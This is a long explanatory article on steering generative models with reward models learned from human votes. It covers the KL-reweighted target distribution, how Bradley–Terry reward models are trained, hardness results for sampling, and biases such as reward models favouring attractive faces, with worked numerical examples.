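# Steering Generative Models with Learned Reward Models, and the Gap between Scoring Samples and Sampling from a Reweighted Distribution

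## Why a score for finished samples is not a way to produce them

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Developers often want to change what such a model produces, for example to get more images that people find attractive or fewer that are unsafe to show. They commonly use a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgments to give a finished image or text a numerical score. Steering means using these scores to make high-scoring samples more frequent. The base model is the pretrained generator before steering, and p_base(x) is the probability that it produces the sample x.

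Most steering methods aim, at least in theory, at a distribution that favours high rewards while staying close to the base model. The usual choice is the reweighted, or "tilted", distribution, which multiplies each sample's base probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results to sum to one. A reward model makes it easy to calculate how far this target shifts the odds between two finished images. Sampling images from the target is much harder, because a generator builds an image through many small steps and the reward model scores only the finished image.

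### How the generators sample

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one in those proportions, appends it and runs the network again. Models of this kind are autoregressive, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) writes as

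p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor comes from a list of probabilities that sums to one over the vocabulary. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out that this local normalisation guarantees that the probabilities of all complete texts also sum to one. There is therefore no need to compute a sum over all possible texts.

To train a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real images, and a network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) shows that this estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurry at first and sharpens as the noise decreases. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, it moves the noisy image slightly towards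 the network's current estimate and adds a little fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail.

A deterministic sampler can run the same trained network without adding fresh noise at each step, so all the randomness comes from the starting noise. Lu shows that sampling with or without fresh noise produces the same distribution of images at every noise level if the network's estimates are exact, although the individual paths differ. Flow matching, the scheme behind many recent image generators, trains a network to predict a velocity that carries each noise sample along a smooth path to an image. These models normally sample deterministically, but *Flow-GRPO* (2025) derives a way to add noise at each step while keeping the same distribution.

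The starting noise fixes part of what a reward model will score before the first denoising step. It typically determines the layout of an image, according to *EliGen* (2025). *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it also strongly influences colours and poses, so a lion and a cat generated from the same starting noise often share a composition. Some starting noises also suit a given prompt better than others. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes noises that lead to faithful images even when the sampler pushes only weakly towards the prompt, and others whose images drift away from the prompt even under a strong push.

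### What reward models and KL divergence measure

A reward model for images takes a finished image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single number. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes two widely used ones: the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates the image alone on a scale of 1 to 10, and HPSv2, which also uses the prompt. A larger recent example comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues added one linear layer to a pretrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, so that it outputs a number. They then trained it on about 5 million votes with a Bradley–Terry objective, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. Many reward models can also supply a gradient, the direction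 in which small changes to the pixels would raise the score. Following the gradient turns one image into a higher-scoring one, but it doesn't guarantee how often each kind of image will appear.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a steered distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = the average, over samples x drawn from q, of log( q(x) / p(x) ).

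KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a base model puts snow in 10 percent of its landscapes and a steered model puts it in half of them, with nothing else changed. The divergence is then 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two models gives about 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the steered model can produce something that the base model cannot. A steered model with a finite KL divergence from the base model can therefore only change the proportions of things that the base model could already make.

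### The two missing quantities

A toy case shows what information a sampler needs that a reward model does not supply. A language model writes two-word texts and opens with A or B, each half the time. A text's weight is the exponential factor by which the target distribution multiplies its probability. Every text that opens with A has weight 2. Of the texts that open with B, nine in ten have weight 1 and one in ten has weight 21. How often should the steered model open with B?

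The typical text that begins with B scores lower than any text that begins with A, so a sampler that judged each opening by its most likely continuation would choose B only one time in three. But continuations of B have weight 1 with probability 0.9 and weight 21 with probability 0.1, so their average weight is 3, compared with 2 for A. The correct share for B is therefore 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent. After writing B, the steered model should choose the rare, high-weight continuation 70 percent of the time.

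The averages 2 and 3 are the prospects of the two partial texts. The value function, which most steering methods try to estimate, is the logarithm of such an average. The average over both openings, 2.5, is the normalising constant Z, the number that the reweighted probabilities are divided by so that they sum to one. In this example, all three can be computed by listing the texts. There are far too many possible images to list, and Lai and colleagues describe the corresponding integral as intractable for most high-dimensional problems. Autoregressive models avoid this obstacle by normalising at every step, but a reward on whole samples reintroduces it.

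Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in their tutorial on steering, *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, that if a sampler could reweight every denoising step by the exact value function, its finished images would follow the reweighted distribution exactly. In practice nobody has the exact value function, and the space of possible images is too large to sum over.

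Diffusion models add a further complication because reward models learn from clean images, whereas a half-finished sample is still partly noise. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists the two usual workarounds. One is to score the network's current estimate of the clean image, which can be badly biased while the noise is heavy. The other is to finish the sample many times and average the results, which takes a lot of computation. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to a goal that applies to the final image and does not directly specify how to change the earlier steps. For language models the partial sample is at least readable text, but it is no easier to know how the finished text will score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies sampling from a language model conditioned on passing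 a yes/no test, and it also trains its value function by completing texts and checking the results.

A family of algorithms called Markov chain Monte Carlo partly avoids the problem of computing Z, because Z cancels in the ratio of two samples' target probabilities. These algorithms propose a change to the current sample, then accept or reject it according to that ratio. However, they can be slow. The sharp guarantees that Lu reviews for one such algorithm rest on assumptions such as strong log-concavity, which roughly means a single well-rounded peak, and real data may have many peaks. Finding one of those peaks is not enough for sampling. If half of the target's probability lies near each of two separate peaks, an optimiser may correctly return either one, but a sampler has to visit both equally often.

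### A score that is easy to compute and impossible to sample from quickly

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that no fast algorithm can turn every easily computed score into a sampler, given a standard assumption in complexity theory.

The base model is just d fair coin flips, each giving +1 or −1. To score a row of flips, the reward function gives each number in a fixed list of d whole numbers the sign of the corresponding flip, adds them up, squares the total and multiplies it by −(d + 5). This takes little arithmetic. The reward is zero if the signed numbers cancel exactly, and −(d + 5) or lower otherwise. After exponentiation, this penalty is so steep that if any row cancels, the cancelling rows together hold at least 200/201 of the target's probability, even though there may be only two of them among the 2^d rows, a row and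 the same row with every sign flipped.

A sampler for the reweighted distribution would therefore return a cancelling row almost every time. But deciding whether one exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof also covers approximate samplers that come reasonably close to the target. Even a fast approximate sampler would thus give fast randomised algorithms for all of those problems, which few computer scientists believe possible.

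The theorem concerns a contrived worst case. The whole numbers in the list can be exponentially large, and the theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with their size. The same paper gives an efficient sampler for every linear reward. An aesthetic score is neither linear nor a disguised partition puzzle, and nobody has shown whether it allows efficient sampling. Still, the proof rules out any general argument that being able to score samples makes it possible to sample efficiently from the reweighted distribution, even when the base model is perfectly known.

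Some of the difficulty comes from measuring closeness by KL divergence. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), a later paper by the same three authors, compares it with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In its example, the base distribution has two equal humps, centred at −2 and 2, and the reward peaks at 2. Under KL divergence, the target keeps both humps but changes their sizes, leaving the left one with about 11 percent of the probability. Under Wasserstein distance, at the strength used in the example, each sample moves halfway towards 2, so the left hump ends up centred at 0. The kind of reward that makes the coin-flip problem intractable becomes manageable under Wasserstein distance, but the target is different and can contain samples that the base model would almost never produce. Uehara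 and colleagues treat every method in their tutorial as an approximation to the KL version.

### Three uses of a score and two ways to go wrong

Practitioners can use the reward at three points. The simplest method, best-of-n selection, generates several samples from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. A second method steers generation by estimating how well partial samples will score when finished, then using those estimates to adjust them or to choose which to continue. The third, fine-tuning, changes the network's weights so that the model produces high-scoring samples on its own. Uehara and colleagues note that the first two methods don't require retraining the generator, but they require extra computation each time it is used.

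With any of these methods, the distribution a developer samples from may differ from the target distribution. This difference is called sampler error, and in a fine-tuned model it can come from the training objective as well as the sampling procedure. Reward error is a separate problem, in which the target itself differs from what people wanted.

Reward models make errors in practice. *HPSv3* (2025) compares eight scorers with human choices between images on four test sets. The best scorer on each set agreed with people between 67.5 and 85.4 percent of the time, and some of the remaining disagreement is presumably because people disagree with one another. Optimisation can make the mismatch worse. When Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev against their own reward model, and separately against a public one called PickScore, the reward kept rising while image quality soon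 levelled off and then fell, which a more accurate sampler would not have fixed.

The average reward can therefore rise even when the sampler has collapsed onto a handful of high-scoring images, far from its target distribution, or when people like the images less than before. Errors in sampling and errors in the reward model can also hide each other. Picking the best of four samples will seldom produce the rare, odd images that a flawed reward model overrates, whereas a method that samples accurately from the reweighted distribution will produce them at the rate set by the flawed scores.

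## How human votes become a reward score

Most reward models for images learn from comparisons. People choose the image they like best from two or more made for the same prompt, and a network learns to score the chosen images higher. In an older method, people rate one image at a time. The LAION aesthetic predictor, released in 2022, learned from such ratings. Its training data came from AVA, a set of rated photographs, and Simulacra, a set of rated AI images, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023).

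The predictor is a small network on top of CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors that can be compared for similarity. It is trained by regression to predict each image's average rating. Because it rates the image alone, an attractive picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a cat. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, tested it on choices by people who had written their own prompts. Its accuracy was 56.8 percent, the same as random guessing, which scores above 50 percent because the test gave partial credit for ties. Ratings also depend on how generous each person is with marks, so one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. Asking people to choose between two images avoids this problem.

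### Collecting the votes

Real users' prompts are skewed toward certain styles. Wu and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large public collection, named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5 percent included "artstation", the name of an art website. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used an algorithm to pick 10,000 widely varied prompts from the same collection. Kirstain and colleagues instead built a web app where people typed whatever they wanted to see.

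The voters' task also varied. In the web app, users saw two images and picked one or declared a tie, after which a new image replaced the rejected one. Xu and colleagues hired trained annotators through a professional company, who first rated each image on seven-point scales for overall quality, match with the prompt and fidelity, which covers errors such as extra legs. They then ranked the four to nine images made for that prompt. Under their guidelines, fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh the match with the prompt, so an ImageReward score mixes looks with safety, unlike the dedicated safety classifiers developers use as filters. The 57 contractors who worked for Wu and colleagues had no special training in art. Their instructions were to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", weighing image quality against the match with the prompt.

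Two of the ImageReward annotators agreed on about 65 percent of image pairs. Agreement depends heavily on how different the images are. In the test set that Wu and colleagues built, annotators agreed on 93.1 percent of the pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 62.1 percent of the pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2, which are closer in quality. Accuracy figures for reward models are therefore hard to compare across test sets. The LAION predictor did no better than guessing on the web app's votes, but it reached 76.8 percent accuracy on Wu and colleagues' test set, where many of the pairs have a clear winner.

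*HPSv3* tried to obtain cleaner votes by accepting only annotators who agreed with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then compared each pair of images, and only pairs where a measure of their agreement exceeded 95 percent were used for training. This filter removes careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which careful people have different tastes. The training data also includes choices that Midjourney users made among their own generated images, which did not go through this filter.

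### From choices to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two images for the same prompt, the probability that a person chooses a is

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the scores are equal, a has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The chance rises to about 73 percent if a scores 1 point higher than b, and about 88 percent if it scores 2 points higher. In general, the odds in favour of a are e^(r(a) − r(b)) to one.

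During training, the network scores both images in a pair. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that these scores imply for the actual choice. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90 percent and 2.3 if it is 10 percent. Each update raises the chosen image's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the scores made the choice less likely. When people disagree about a pair, their votes change the difference in scores in opposite directions, and these changes balance once the network has seen many votes. If 75 of 100 people choose a over b, the loss on that pair is lowest when a's score exceeds b's by log 3, or about 1.1.

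A ranking of four images gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36, if there are no ties. Wu and colleagues, like Kirstain and colleagues, write the model as a softmax over two scores, which is the same formula in another notation. Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each image, which pulls the two scores together. They also give less weight to each comparison from a prompt that appears often, so that a few popular prompts don't dominate training.

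HPSv3 refines this method: its network outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score, and the predicted probability is the sigmoid averaged over the two images' score distributions. A wide spread moves this probability towards 50 percent, so training penalizes the network less when an annotator's choice contradicts its prediction on a hard pair.

### Five reward models compared

Training a reward model from scratch would need far more votes than anyone has, so developers start from a backbone, a network that already relates images to text. PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP, which encodes the image and the prompt as separate vectors. The score is the similarity of the two vectors times a learned multiplier. ImageReward uses BLIP, which lets image and text features interact before a small added network, the scoring head, outputs one number. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, BLIP predicted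 held-out choices slightly better than CLIP, with 65.1 percent accuracy against 63.0 percent. The two later models use vision-language models, language models that also take images as input.

| Reward model | Votes | What voters did | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 pairs, from 8,878 prompts | Trained annotators ranked images by match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | BLIP with a scoring head |
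| PickScore (2023) | 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 app users | Users picked the image they preferred for their own prompt, or declared a tie | CLIP |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,090 choices by 57 contractors | Contractors ranked images by aesthetic appeal, quality and match with the prompt | CLIP |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million pairs | Screened annotators chose by aesthetics, match with the prompt and coherence; Midjourney users picked favourites | Qwen2-VL with a scoring head |
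| Arena reward model (2026) | About 5 million votes | Visitors compared two images for their own prompt | Qwen3.6-27B with one linear layer |

The Arena votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 image generators. Before training, Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. They also slightly varied the colours of the training images and added faint noise to make the scores less sensitive to small differences in colour and noise.

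The LAION predictor and the three reward models from 2023 were trained on photographs and on images from early generators such as the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, found that these older scorers often undervalue richly detailed images. They argue that because CLIP learned to measure how well an image matches a text, details that the prompt doesn't mention can lower the score. They took images that users had preferred in Pick-a-Pic and paired each with a newer image made from a more elaborate version of the prompt. PickScore ranked the newer image higher in 75 percent of pairs, HPSv2 in 72 percent and ImageReward in 58 percent. However, they assumed that the newer image was always better, and people may also have preferred the older image in some of the pairs counted as errors.

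Researchers still use the older scorers, as Ban and colleagues did with PickScore, partly because these are public and need little compute. The older work also influences newer reward models. The real photographs chosen for HPSv3, released in 2025, were those that an aesthetic predictor placed in the top 10 percent of their category, so HPSv3 partly reflects the tastes of the people who rated images for that predictor.

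### What a score means

Voters only compare images made for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for the prompt "a cat" doesn't change the differences between those scores, so the probability of each vote stays the same. The votes therefore contain no information about whether a typical cat picture should score higher than a typical city street. The network still produces an overall level of scores for each prompt, but that level comes from its design and earlier training.

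This arbitrary constant does not affect steering for a single prompt, because it multiplies every image's weight by the same factor, which the normalising constant Z cancels. It can distort results when someone applies one reward threshold to all prompts or compares averages over different sets of prompts. Wu and colleagues avoid the second problem in their benchmark by running every generator on the same 3,200 prompts. In fine-tuning, Ban and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting each prompt's average reward from the rewards of its images.

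The size of a gap does carry information, as a pair of portraits in Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, illustrates. One is an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, with visible flaws such as misshapen irises. The other is an unattractive face from GPT-Image-2, a 2026 generator, with no obvious flaws. For the neutral prompt "a photo of a face", PickScore gives the first 20.52 and the second 20.03. The gap is 0.49, so the predicted chance that a voter picks the flawed but attractive face is

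1 / (1 + e^(−0.49)) ≈ 0.62.

That is a prediction about voters like those who used the web app in 2023, none of whom saw an image from GPT-Image-2.

The same gap determines how strongly steering favours the first portrait. Reweighting multiplies the odds of generating it rather than the second by e^(0.49/β), where a higher temperature β weakens the reward's effect. At β = 1 the factor is 1.63, which equals the predicted odds in a vote. At β = 0.1 it is about 134, so a modest preference among voters can become a near-certainty in the generated images.

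Readers need to know the scale of the reward to interpret a value of β. Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 on similarities divided by a learned number, but they publish its scores as similarities times 100. Other researchers omit the 100. For example, Mannering and colleagues report scores of 0.30 and 0.26 for the two portraits, using an updated version called HPSv2.1. Without rescaling, that gap implies that the higher-scoring portrait has a 51 percent chance of winning a vote. Multiplied by 100, it implies a chance of about 98 percent. Someone who copies a value of β from one paper and a reward from another could end up with almost no steering or with far too much.

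Even on the right scale, the probabilities describe the votes used in training. HPSv3 was trained mostly on pairs on which people largely agreed, so its score gaps probably overstate how often a single person would prefer the higher-scoring sample.

### How a bias passes from votes to images

People voting for the better image appear to care more about how it looks than about whether it contains everything they asked for. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers judge pairs of images overall and on six qualities. Overall preference correlated strongly with aesthetics but only weakly with the presence of the requested objects. Kirstain and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in PickScore, which often favoured the more attractive image, sometimes even when it followed the prompt less closely.

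Mannering and colleagues traced one such preference, for attractive faces, from voters through reward models to generated images. They first asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces each. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The researchers asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive each face was.

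The analysis compared the two real photographs in each set, which should differ little in technical quality. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the quality instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). The attractiveness ratings came last, so some participants may have rated a face as attractive because they had already ranked it highly.

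The researchers then tested whether reward models share the preference. They used an image editor to vary 40 attributes, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness, one at a time in 100 portraits, which produced 16,000 images. They measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of each edit. For attractiveness, the correlation was 0.68 in HPSv2.1, 0.64 in PickScore, 0.52 in HPSv3 and 0.49 in MPS, another model trained on human comparisons. In all four, no other attribute had a stronger correlation. ImageReward's correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when each portrait came with a detailed caption instead of "a photo of a face".

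An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also change other things, such as lighting or sharpness. The correlation with HPSv3 scores still appeared in unedited photographs, though it was weaker, at 0.35 in each of two collections. The role of the votes is harder to establish. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, and ordinary CLIP did not show this pattern, which suggests that training on preferences introduced it. Mannering and colleagues also point out that the instructions given to ImageReward's annotators emphasized personal taste the least. But ImageReward also uses a different backbone, and the 47 participants had not voted in any of the original datasets.

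The researchers steered image generators with HPSv2.1 using ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the reward. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and a separate network rated the attractiveness of the results from 0 to 1. Across 5,000 images from the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so it should have penalised this change, yet its average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. On another generator, SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose less, from 0.49 to 0.69.

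In a smaller test with three prompts and 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Most of the faces that changed age group became younger. ReNO optimizes for high scores and doesn't sample from the reweighted distribution, so these numbers show the direction of the reward's effect but not how large the effect would be under correct sampling at a given β.

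Mannering and colleagues also tested a correction that adds to each score a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness, plus a constant. They chose the multiplier and the constant so that the new score would carry as little information about attractiveness as possible while staying close to the old one. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and checked it on 9,000 others. With HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all combinations of four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

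The correction is easy to apply because it doesn't change the reward model. But it relies on a second network to score attractiveness, so that network's errors carry over into the corrected scores. Low correlations also don't show that people would agree more with the corrected scores. The finding about instructions may be more useful in the long run, since better-worded instructions could reduce the bias before it enters the data.

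### One taste or many

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object to any single aesthetic standard. They argue that aesthetic training can override what a user asked for, an effect they call "reversed alignment". A system that always moves towards conventional beauty fails users who want harsh colours or a deliberately ugly picture. They add that averaging discards disagreement, which is where unconventional tastes would appear. According to Mannering and colleagues' summary of these results, reward models give lower scores to abstract art and to faces with negative expressions.

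Suppose 60 percent of voters choose image a and 40 percent choose image b. Everyone might find the images almost equally good, or two groups might have strong and opposite tastes. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per image fits the same score gap, about 0.4, in both cases. Steering then favours a for everyone, including any who strongly prefer b.

One way to handle disagreement between raters is to learn a separate score for each person. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of some 5,000 images, with 15 people rating each image. Their reward model, PAMELA, takes in the image, the prompt and information about the viewer, such as age, gender and past ratings. They tested it on pairs where two people had made opposite choices. A shared score can be right for only one of the two people, so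 its accuracy on these pairs is 50 percent. PAMELA did slightly better, reaching 61.4 percent for people whose earlier ratings it had learned from and 55.2 percent for newcomers.

In a second test, a language model repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise the reward, and people compared the resulting images without knowing how each was made. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 7,650 comparisons and reported the scores as Elo ratings, where a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. Images tailored to the viewer scored 1065, images tailored to someone else 1038, and the original images 1016. A viewer would choose the personally tailored image over the original about 57 percent of the time, and over one tailored to another person about 54 percent. Images optimised for HPSv3 scored 959, below the originals. The test covered six users and 18 prompts. Even so, images tailored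 to other people outscored the originals, which suggests that much of taste is shared.

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less data from each person. An evaluator scores every image on the same 50 visual dimensions, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Only the weights differ between users, and the method fits them to each user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Bai and colleagues tested it on hundreds of Pick-a-Pic users. For those with 31 to 60 recorded choices, it predicted new choices with 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent when everyone had the same weights. For people with very few recorded choices, the method starts from weights that reflect the whole population and limits how far they can change.

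Personal scores address whose taste should count, but Guo and colleagues' complaint is also about following instructions. A person who usually prefers attractive faces may still ask for an unattractive one, perhaps to illustrate a story. A score learned from that person's past votes could work against that request, as HPSv2.1 does.

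## The reweighted distribution that exact steering aims at

A reward model's scores, whoever's votes they reflect, do not settle how often each image should appear. That also depends on the base model and on the temperature β. The reweighted distribution combines all three:

p_β(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over samples from the base model. The reweighted distribution is the exact solution to a simple optimisation problem, though many other formulas would also favour high rewards while keeping some resemblance to the base model.

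### The problem that the formula solves

Let q be any distribution over finished samples. Its value is its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(q) = (average of r(x) under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p_base)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces this objective to control theory. Researchers began using it to fine-tune language models in 2019.

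To find the best q, compare it with p_β. Taking logarithms in the formula for p_β gives log p_β(x) = log p_base(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q ‖ p_β) = KL(q ‖ p_base) − (average of r(x) under q)/β + log Z.

The first two terms on the right equal −J(q)/β, so

J(q) = β [log Z − KL(q ‖ p_β)].

On the right-hand side, only the KL term depends on q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p_β are identical. J is therefore at most β log Z, and only p_β reaches that value. Any other distribution falls short by β times its KL divergence from p_β. This assumes Z is finite, which it is whenever the reward has an upper limit.

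A real generator cannot represent every distribution. Among those it can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest KL(q ‖ p_β), which is called the reverse KL. The reverse KL heavily penalises a model for producing samples that the target almost never produces, but penalises it less for leaving out part of the target.

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can produce only a single bell curve. Copying one hump gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A wide curve with the target's overall mean and spread gives about 3.7 nats, because many of its samples land between the humps. Maximising J over single bell curves would therefore discard half of the target.

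### Four images worked in full

Imagine a base model that can produce only four images, with β set to 1.

| Image | Base probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Base × exp(r) | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3 | 20.09 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The products in the fifth column add up to Z, about 3.43, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Image 4 has the highest reward, but image 3 is slightly more likely after reweighting because the base model is three times as likely to produce it as image 4. The mean reward rises from 0.75 to about 1.76. Since log(p_β(x)/p_base(x)) is r(x) − log Z here, the KL divergence from the base model is 1.76 − 1.23, or about 0.53 nats.

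The objective J is 0.75 for the base model, whose KL penalty is zero, and log Z, or about 1.23, for the reweighted distribution. Maximising reward alone would mean always producing image 4. The reward would then be 3, but the KL divergence from the base model would be log 20, which is also almost exactly 3. At this temperature, J would therefore be close to zero, which is lower than the unsteered base model's 0.75.

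Because p_β always scores at least as high as the base model on mean reward minus the KL penalty, its penalty cannot exceed its gain in mean reward. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this to show that KL(p_β ‖ p_base) is at most that gain divided by β. In the example, this limit is about 1.01 nats, nearly twice the actual divergence.

### What the temperature changes

The same four images give very different targets at other temperatures. The last column shows the chance that two independent draws produce the same image, so a lower number means more variety.

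| β | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.306 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.83 | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 |

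As β grows, every factor exp(r/β) approaches 1 and the target approaches the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the image with the highest reward. If several images tie, they keep their base proportions. With a yes/no reward, this limit is the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to samples that pass. Dymetman points out that setting β to exactly zero is different, because every way of dividing the probability among the tied images then has the same expected reward.

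Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that pure reward maximisation collapses even when the reward is perfect. If one sample is the best, a generator that maximises the average reward will produce only that sample. They grant that a single best output may be enough for translation or summarisation. But someone who asks an image generator for four pictures of a cat usually wants four different pictures.

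Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. With β = 1 and rewards of 0, 10, 20 and 30, the four images would have the probabilities in the last row of the table. Papers differ in notation as well as in reward scale. Lu uses β for the inverse of the temperature, so a large β there means strong steering.

### The base model as a prior

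Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the reweighted distribution is the posterior.

In the four-image example, subtracting 3 from every reward leaves p_β unchanged because Z absorbs the constant. exp(r) then lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. Suppose a reviewer looks at images from the base model and approves each with probability exp(r), which is about 5 percent for image 1, 14 percent for image 2, 37 percent for image 3 and 100 percent for image 4. The reviewer's approval is the evidence. About 17 percent of all images are approved, and the approved ones follow exactly the reweighted distribution.

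Lu notes that if the reward is the log probability that an image fits a given label, the reweighted distribution at β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditioned on that label. A reward learned from votes has no such interpretation. Differences between its scores predict how people vote, but it doesn't follow that a generator should change its own odds by the same factor. Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiating the reward as the standard way, though not the only way, to turn it into a distribution.

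*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a target proportional to exp(r) alone, obtained by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely. With only two outputs, their frequencies would equal the vote shares that the reward model predicts. For the four images, the target would be about 3, 9, 24 and 64 percent. This is more concentrated than p_β at the same temperature, because the base model no longer lowers image 4's share. The drawback for real images is that, without the base model, only the reward would distinguish a plausible picture from noise.

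The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target from sampling from it, and so separates reward error from sampler error. Korbak and colleagues concede that it helps little in choosing β. They also note that it had not explained why, during training, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The exact target behaves similarly, since the gain in mean reward divided by the square root of the KL divergence is between 1.27 and 1.40 in every steered row of the temperature table. This may be part of the explanation, although a training run need not pass through the exact targets.

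### Why the exact target can still collapse

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the variety of the base model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a mathematical guarantee. If the base model gives every output some probability, so does the distribution that maximises J, and the paper concludes that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The premise is correct, but the guarantee is weak. At β = 0.1, image 4 appears more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though all four images still have some probability.

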